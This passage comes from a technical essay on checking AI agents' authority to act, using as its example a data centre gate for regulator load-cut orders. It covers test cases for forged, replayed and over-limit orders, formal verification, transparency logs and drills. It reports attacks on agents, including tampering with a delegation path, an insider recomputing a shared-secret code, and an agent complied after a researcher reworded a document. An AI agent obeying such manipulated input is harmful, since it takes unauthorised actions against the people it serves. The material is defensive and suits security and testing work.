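Call-backs also fail when every site calls at once. If the regulator has three phone lines and each call takes two minutes, 75 sites need 50 minutes to get through, and only three can finish in the two minutes to spare. The regulator could instead publish the numbers of its current orders on a second channel, such as a radio broadcast, so that all sites can check at the same time. This helps against a forger who controls the network between the regulator and the sites, but not against one inside the regulator who controls both channels.

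### Emergency powers with a later review

The regulator might let a single duty officer act when the others don't answer. With the earlier figures, the regulator can reach at least one of five officers in 99.97% of emergencies, but an attacker has a 22.6% chance of holding at least one of their keys. Because of that risk, the power given to a single officer has to be small. One signature could allow a cut of 5 megawatts per site for 30 minutes, after which the gates would restore the load unless two more officers had signed. The gates would also have to refuse a second emergency order until someone had reviewed the first, or an attacker could send a new one every half hour.

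US law has a similar arrangement for wiretaps. In certain emergencies, investigators can start one without a court order, but they must apply for the order within 48 hours. A company that releases data in an emergency could likewise ask the requester to send a court order afterward. This wouldn't retrieve the data, but an impostor would have no order to send, so the company could warn the victim within days.

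Someone other than the person who used the emergency power has to review every use. Otherwise the emergency route can become routine because it is quicker. More than one in four of the roughly 127,000 demands that Verizon received in the second half of 2023 were emergency requests. Many were probably real emergencies, but we can't tell how many from the total.

### Which actions can go ahead without a finished check

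The remaining choice is what the gate does when a check can't finish at all, for example because the storm has cut the site's connection. The operator should decide this beforehand for each type of action:

| Action | If the check cannot finish | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read the power meter | Go ahead | It changes nothing |
| Start the generators without connecting them | Go ahead and alert the control room | Staff can stop them again at little cost |
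| Cut 40 megawatts | Refuse and phone the regulator | A false cut can endanger the grid |
| Reconnect 40 megawatts during an ordered cut | Refuse | It could worsen a real shortage |
| Send customers' data to an outsider | Refuse | Nobody can take it back |

This table applies only to checks that the gate could not complete. If an order fails a check, for example because its signature is invalid, the gate refuses it however close the deadline is.

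An attacker who blocks the status server could get an action through a gate that fails open or, during a real shortage, stop genuine cuts at a gate that fails closed. A second route for status lists makes this attack harder. The grid operator can also disconnect a site's supply line from its own substation. The site then loses its whole supply instead of having an orderly cut of 40 megawatts, but this method doesn't depend on the gate or the agent.

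## Testing and auditing the whole arrangement

Someone at the data centre has to approve the gate before it controls the switches, and that person can't check a supplier's assurance that "the agent only obeys genuine orders". Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, argues that nobody can check a claim about an agent until it specifies four things: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records needed to decide whether the claim is true and who writes them, and a rule for reaching a verdict. Here, the claim might be that every cut the site made for the regulator in January was within an order that met version 4 of the load-cut power. The records would be the regulator's list of signed orders, the gate's log, and the grid operator's meter on the site's supply line.

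An auditor can only check that claim once January is over. Before the gate goes live, the data centre has to rely on tests.

### A test for each kind of fault

| Test | What happens | Correct verdict | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | A valid order for 40 MW arrives | Accept | 0.1 seconds, with the cut in place by 18:10 |
| Altered | Someone changes 4 MW to 40 after signing | Refuse: *invalid signature* | 0.1 seconds |
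| Replayed | The same order arrives again two minutes later | Refuse: *already used* | 0.1 seconds |
| Expired | The order ran out a minute ago | Refuse: *expired* | 0.1 seconds |
| Misaddressed | The order names another site | Refuse: *wrong recipient* | 0.1 seconds |
| Over the limit | A correctly signed order asks for 60 MW | Refuse: *outside authority* | 0.1 seconds |
| Revoked | The order carries the signature of a suspended key | Refuse: *withdrawn* | 0.1 seconds, once the notice arrives (within 6 minutes) |
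| Former office-holder | The old chair signs with the key that the office replaced on 9 January | Refuse: *unknown key* | 0.1 seconds |
| Status service down | The order is valid, but the gate's last status list is too old | Refuse: *status unknown*, and phone the regulator | 1 minute |
| Signers unreachable | Only two of the five duty officers answer | No 40 MW order; one officer can order 5 MW | 4 minutes |

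The tests include a genuine order because a gate that refused everything would pass most of the others. Each false order should have exactly one fault, and the tester should check the logged reason as well as the verdict. For example, if the tester replays an order the next day, the gate will refuse it because it has expired, which doesn't test the record of used numbers.

Some tests need a valid signature on an improper order, such as the one for 60 megawatts. The tester should sign these orders with test keys and send them to an identical gate that has no connection to the switches. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) reports that Fina, a Croatian certificate issuer, used its live key for internal tests and in doing so issued twelve real certificates for an internet address that Cloudflare uses. The live gate still needs its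 own check, because it has different keys installed. The regulator could send it a harmless order, such as a power ceiling above the site's current use.

Donno, Mehmood and Kralevska (2026), in *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems*, ran similar tests on four agents that passed along an invented medical claim. The system blocked 14 of 15 kinds of attack. In the remaining one, tested separately, the researchers added a permission to one link in the delegation path. The program that checks the path missed the change because it compared only the names and order of the agents. It would also have missed the grid operator's attempt to raise a 40-megawatt limit to 60.

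They then tested an attack by a dishonest insider. The agents protected the claim's limits with a code computed from a shared secret, so the hospital's agent could raise the maximum payment from €120 to €9,000, recalculate the code and pass every check. The data centre should likewise run some tests in which the attacker holds the grid operator's own key.

### What a clean result proves

The approver needs three figures: the share of false orders that the gate accepts, the share of genuine orders that it refuses, and the time it takes to reach a verdict. A genuine order accepted too late should count as refused. The slowest verdicts matter more than the average. In the tests by Donno and colleagues, security processing took a median of 5.1 milliseconds, but one run in twenty took more than 13 milliseconds.

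The figures should also cover the regulator's side, because an order that the officers fail to sign never reaches the gate.

If the gate accepts a false order with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1% and n = 300, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%, so a tester who sees no failures in 300 trials can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. With no failures, the 95% upper limit is roughly 3/n, so showing a rate below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials. One failure in 300 raises the limit to about 1.6%.

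A 1% failure rate would be far too high for a gate. A forger who sent 300 different orders would have a 95% chance of getting at least one through, and at 40 orders a minute, sending them would take less than eight minutes.

The trials also have to be independent. The gate is ordinary code, so sending it the same altered order 300 times proves little more than sending it once. Donno and colleagues ran five attacks 100 times each, and their system refused all 500 false requests. They don't treat the result as an estimate of how often the system would stop other attacks.

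Even if a tester varies the figures, the fields and the gate's clock, the result applies only to attacks like those tried. Suppose a rare character in the legal-basis field makes the gate err, and it appears in one false order in 10,000. A random sample of 300 false orders would miss the fault 97% of the time, while an attacker who found it could use it in every order. Attackers also adapt, like the researcher in *Agents of Chaos* who reworded a document until the agent complied.

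### Searching every sequence of messages

Formal analysis can cover cases that no tester thought of. An analyst describes the protocol as a set of rules for what each participant must have before it acts, and what it then sends or stores. A program such as Tamarin or ProVerif looks for any sequence of steps that breaks a stated property. It assumes an attacker who can read, block, change and replay every message on the network. For the load-cut order, the property might be:

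Cut(site, order) at time i ⇒ Signed(regulator, site, order) at some time j < i, with no other Cut(site, order)

The property to check is that a site makes a cut only if the regulator has already signed that order for that site, and makes the cut only once. The program may prove this for any number of sites and orders, find a sequence of steps that violates it, or run forever without giving an answer.

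*A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (Jiang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used Tamarin to analyze AP2 and three other payment protocols, and reported 40 previously undocumented problems, ten of them in AP2. In one of the other protocols, if a server records a customer's spending but its reply gets lost, the customer's software tries again and the server counts the same spending twice, although no single step breaks the rules. The same error could occur if the gate repeated a command after a power failure.

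Jiang and colleagues also checked that an ordinary payment could still go through in each model. Without that check, a proof that nothing forbidden happens might mean very little, because it would also hold for a protocol in which nothing happens.

Their proofs assume that the cryptography is sound and that honest participants keep their keys safe. An analyst who wants to learn what a thief could do with the regulator's key would have to include the theft in the model. The model also has to match the specification, which Tamarin can't check, and the software may differ from both. When the researchers tested the new problems they had found in the x402 protocol on three implementations, five occurred in all three, but extra checks in two of the implementations blocked two others. Such models usually cover the order of events but not how long they take, so a proof would not show that the cut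 happens within ten minutes.

It is worth testing and auditing the specification before writing the software, because it can have faults of its own. *A2ABreak* (2026) describes eleven weaknesses in the A2A protocol that an attacker can exploit even if every program follows the specification exactly.

### A claim about authorisation that evidence could refute

Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández propose the falsifiable hypothesis that a cryptographic check can tie together an agent, a specific request, the circumstances and the applicable policy, while keeping some of the information private. A design fails to do this if an attacker can take a proof made for one agent or request and get it accepted for another.

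The prototype uses a zero-knowledge proof, which proves a statement to a verifier without revealing the facts behind it. For example, the data centre's agent could prove to the grid operator that a planned cut spares every exempt customer, without disclosing who those customers are.

The agent keeps a secret, some private facts and its plan. It sends a gateway a proof, along with an identifier calculated from the secret, a hash of the plan, a single-use number and a time. The proof shows that the agent knows the secret behind the identifier, that the plan matches the hash, and that the facts and the plan satisfy the policy. The gateway verifies the proof, then checks that the number is unused and the time is acceptable.

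The researchers list seven representative tests: a valid request, a wrong secret, a substituted identifier, a changed request hash, facts that fail the policy, a reused number and altered public values. They don't report failure rates or call this a complete security evaluation. Over 20 runs, making a proof took an average of 352 milliseconds and checking it took 309, including the time to start the software. That is slow compared with a signature check but easily fast enough for the load-cut order.

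The prototype ties each proof to an agent and a plan, and the gateway blocks replays. But the prototype ties the proof only partly to the policy and not at all to the circumstances, so it couldn't distinguish an evening with a declared shortage from a mild one. The proof also comes before the action, so it can't show that the agent carried out the approved plan. At the data centre, the gate mostly closes this gap by comparing the command with the order and sending the command to the switches itself.

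Nobody has independently audited the prototype's cryptographic circuit, and the researchers haven't tested it on a chain of delegations. The proof system also needs a one-time setup, and anyone who kept the secret numbers from it could forge proofs, as could anyone with a large quantum computer. The work so far shows that parts of the hypothesis are feasible but doesn't settle the whole.

### Records that the gate does not write

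Once the gate is running, an auditor can compare its log with the other records. Suppose the log attributes a 40-megawatt cut on 20 January to the regulator, and the meter confirms the cut. If the regulator's list of orders is complete and contains no matching order, this one case contradicts the claim about January. If a disk failure has destroyed the list for that day, Zhao's verdict is "undecidable", and the auditor should say which record is missing. Supporting the claim is harder, because the auditor needs evidence about every cut.

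Signatures and hash chains protect the entries in a log but can't reveal an event that nobody recorded. Zhao cites an experiment in which researchers introduced 28 omissions and fabrications into the log that an agent's software kept about itself. The log's hash chain exposed none of them, while a log kept outside that software exposed all 28. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) explains that a company's signature on its own record commits the company to that account but doesn't prove that the action happened.

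In *Notarized Agents*, Figuera (2026) proposes that the service receiving an agent's request should sign a receipt, encrypt it for the agent's owner and publish it in a public log. At the data centre, the switch controller could sign a receipt for every command. The grid operator's meter provides even better evidence because the data centre doesn't control it.

### A public log of signed orders

The DigiNotar break-in prompted Certificate Transparency, which applies this idea to website certificates. Issuers publish certificates in public logs, and many browsers reject a certificate that lacks signed receipts from at least two logs. Website owners can search the logs for certificates they never requested.

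Such a log is append-only: its operator can add entries but can't secretly change or delete them. The log's software hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until one hash covers everything. Any change to an old entry would change this final hash. To prove that an order is among a million entries, the log needs to supply only 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. Other organisations, called witnesses, can sign each new final hash after checking that entries have only been added. This makes it hard for the operator to show the regulator one version of the log and the gates another.

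The regulator could publish every load-cut order this way and attach the proof, and the gates would refuse any order without one. Anyone who stole the regulator's key would then have to publish their forged order, and the regulator would see that no officer had approved it. Sigsum is a log of this kind for signatures in general, designed to expose misuse even if the attacker controls the signer's key, the log and some of the witnesses. The cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda explains that in newer logs the receiving program checks the proof itself, whereas Certificate Transparency relies on the log's signed receipt.

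A log exposes a forged order but doesn't stop it. The gate would still accept the order because the signature and the proof are both valid, so somebody has to notice the log entry. Fina's certificates for Cloudflare's IP address began appearing in February 2024, but Cloudflare didn't respond until September 2025, although it runs both a log and a monitoring service. Its alerts didn't cover certificates for IP addresses, and it had left alerts off for some of its domains because its filters were too weak for the volume of entries. Staff also misjudged two reports sent directly to the company. Fina revoked the last certificates 19 hours after Cloudflare's staff picked up a third report on a public mailing list. Cloudflare found no sign that anyone had misused the certificates.

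The load-cut order allows ten minutes, so a program should compare each new entry with the officers' record of decisions and suspend the key if there is no match. The gates could also wait one minute before acting on an order. This would use about half the spare time in the ten-minute schedule but give the suspension a chance to arrive first.

### Logging orders that have to stay secret

Publishing load-cut orders could show an attacker where the grid is weakest. Courts have a similar problem with surveillance orders they seal, or keep secret. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park and colleagues, 2018) describes a public log for such orders in the United States. The judge posts the date when the seal ends and a commitment, which fixes the order's text without revealing it. A simple way to make a commitment is to combine the order with a long random number and hash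 the result. If the order were hashed alone, anyone could hash every plausible load-cut order and look for a match. When the seal ends, the judge publishes the order and the number, and anyone can check them against the commitment.

Police and companies add zero-knowledge proofs that the request and the data match the order. These proofs would make it harder to repeat the fraud of a Brooklyn prosecutor who was arrested in 2016 after forging judges' signatures to keep an illegal wiretap running for about a year.

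The existence of a commitment can reveal too much. In an area with little crime, suspects might change their behaviour if they learned that a local judge had approved any surveillance at all. The regulator could hide the timing of its orders by posting a commitment every hour, most of them to a blank text. But while orders are sealed, only the regulator can tell a forged one from a genuine one.

The police and a company could also agree to log nothing. Frankle and colleagues rely on judges to catch this when the data comes up as evidence in court. A gate that requires proof of logging would catch it sooner, unless the data centre was part of the scheme.

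### Drills with a deadline and a missing key holder

Once a month, the regulator could run the whole procedure with test keys and an order with a signed label marking it as practice, because software tests don't show whether officers will answer their phones. Only the organiser knows which evening the test will happen. The organiser picks two of the five duty officers at random and tells them not to answer. The other three have to sign within four minutes, and observers time every step up to 18:10. At 18:06, the regulator cancels the order to see whether the cancellation reaches the gates before the generators take over.

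In another drill, three officers are missing, so the regulator should be unable to issue a 40-megawatt order. The staff pass if one officer orders the 5-megawatt emergency cut within the time limit. If anyone signs with an absent colleague's device, the staff fail, even if the cut is on time. The organiser can add a caller who claims to be a senior official and tells the staff to bypass the gate.

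Racioppi's plan for testing Mandato includes measurements that would suit these drills, such as how long people take to confirm an action and how often they abandon the request. The plan also includes restarting the proxy and interrupting the service that makes the proxy's decisions, then checking that every action still appears in the log.

Monthly drills are too few to measure rare failures. Twelve successes show only that the failure rate is probably below 22%. With the earlier figures, the regulator would reach fewer than three officers in one emergency in seventeen, yet all twelve drills would succeed about half the time. Weekly test calls to all five officers would produce 260 results a year, enough to estimate their response rate to within about five percentage points. Some of those calls should take place during storms, when the phone network is most likely to fail.
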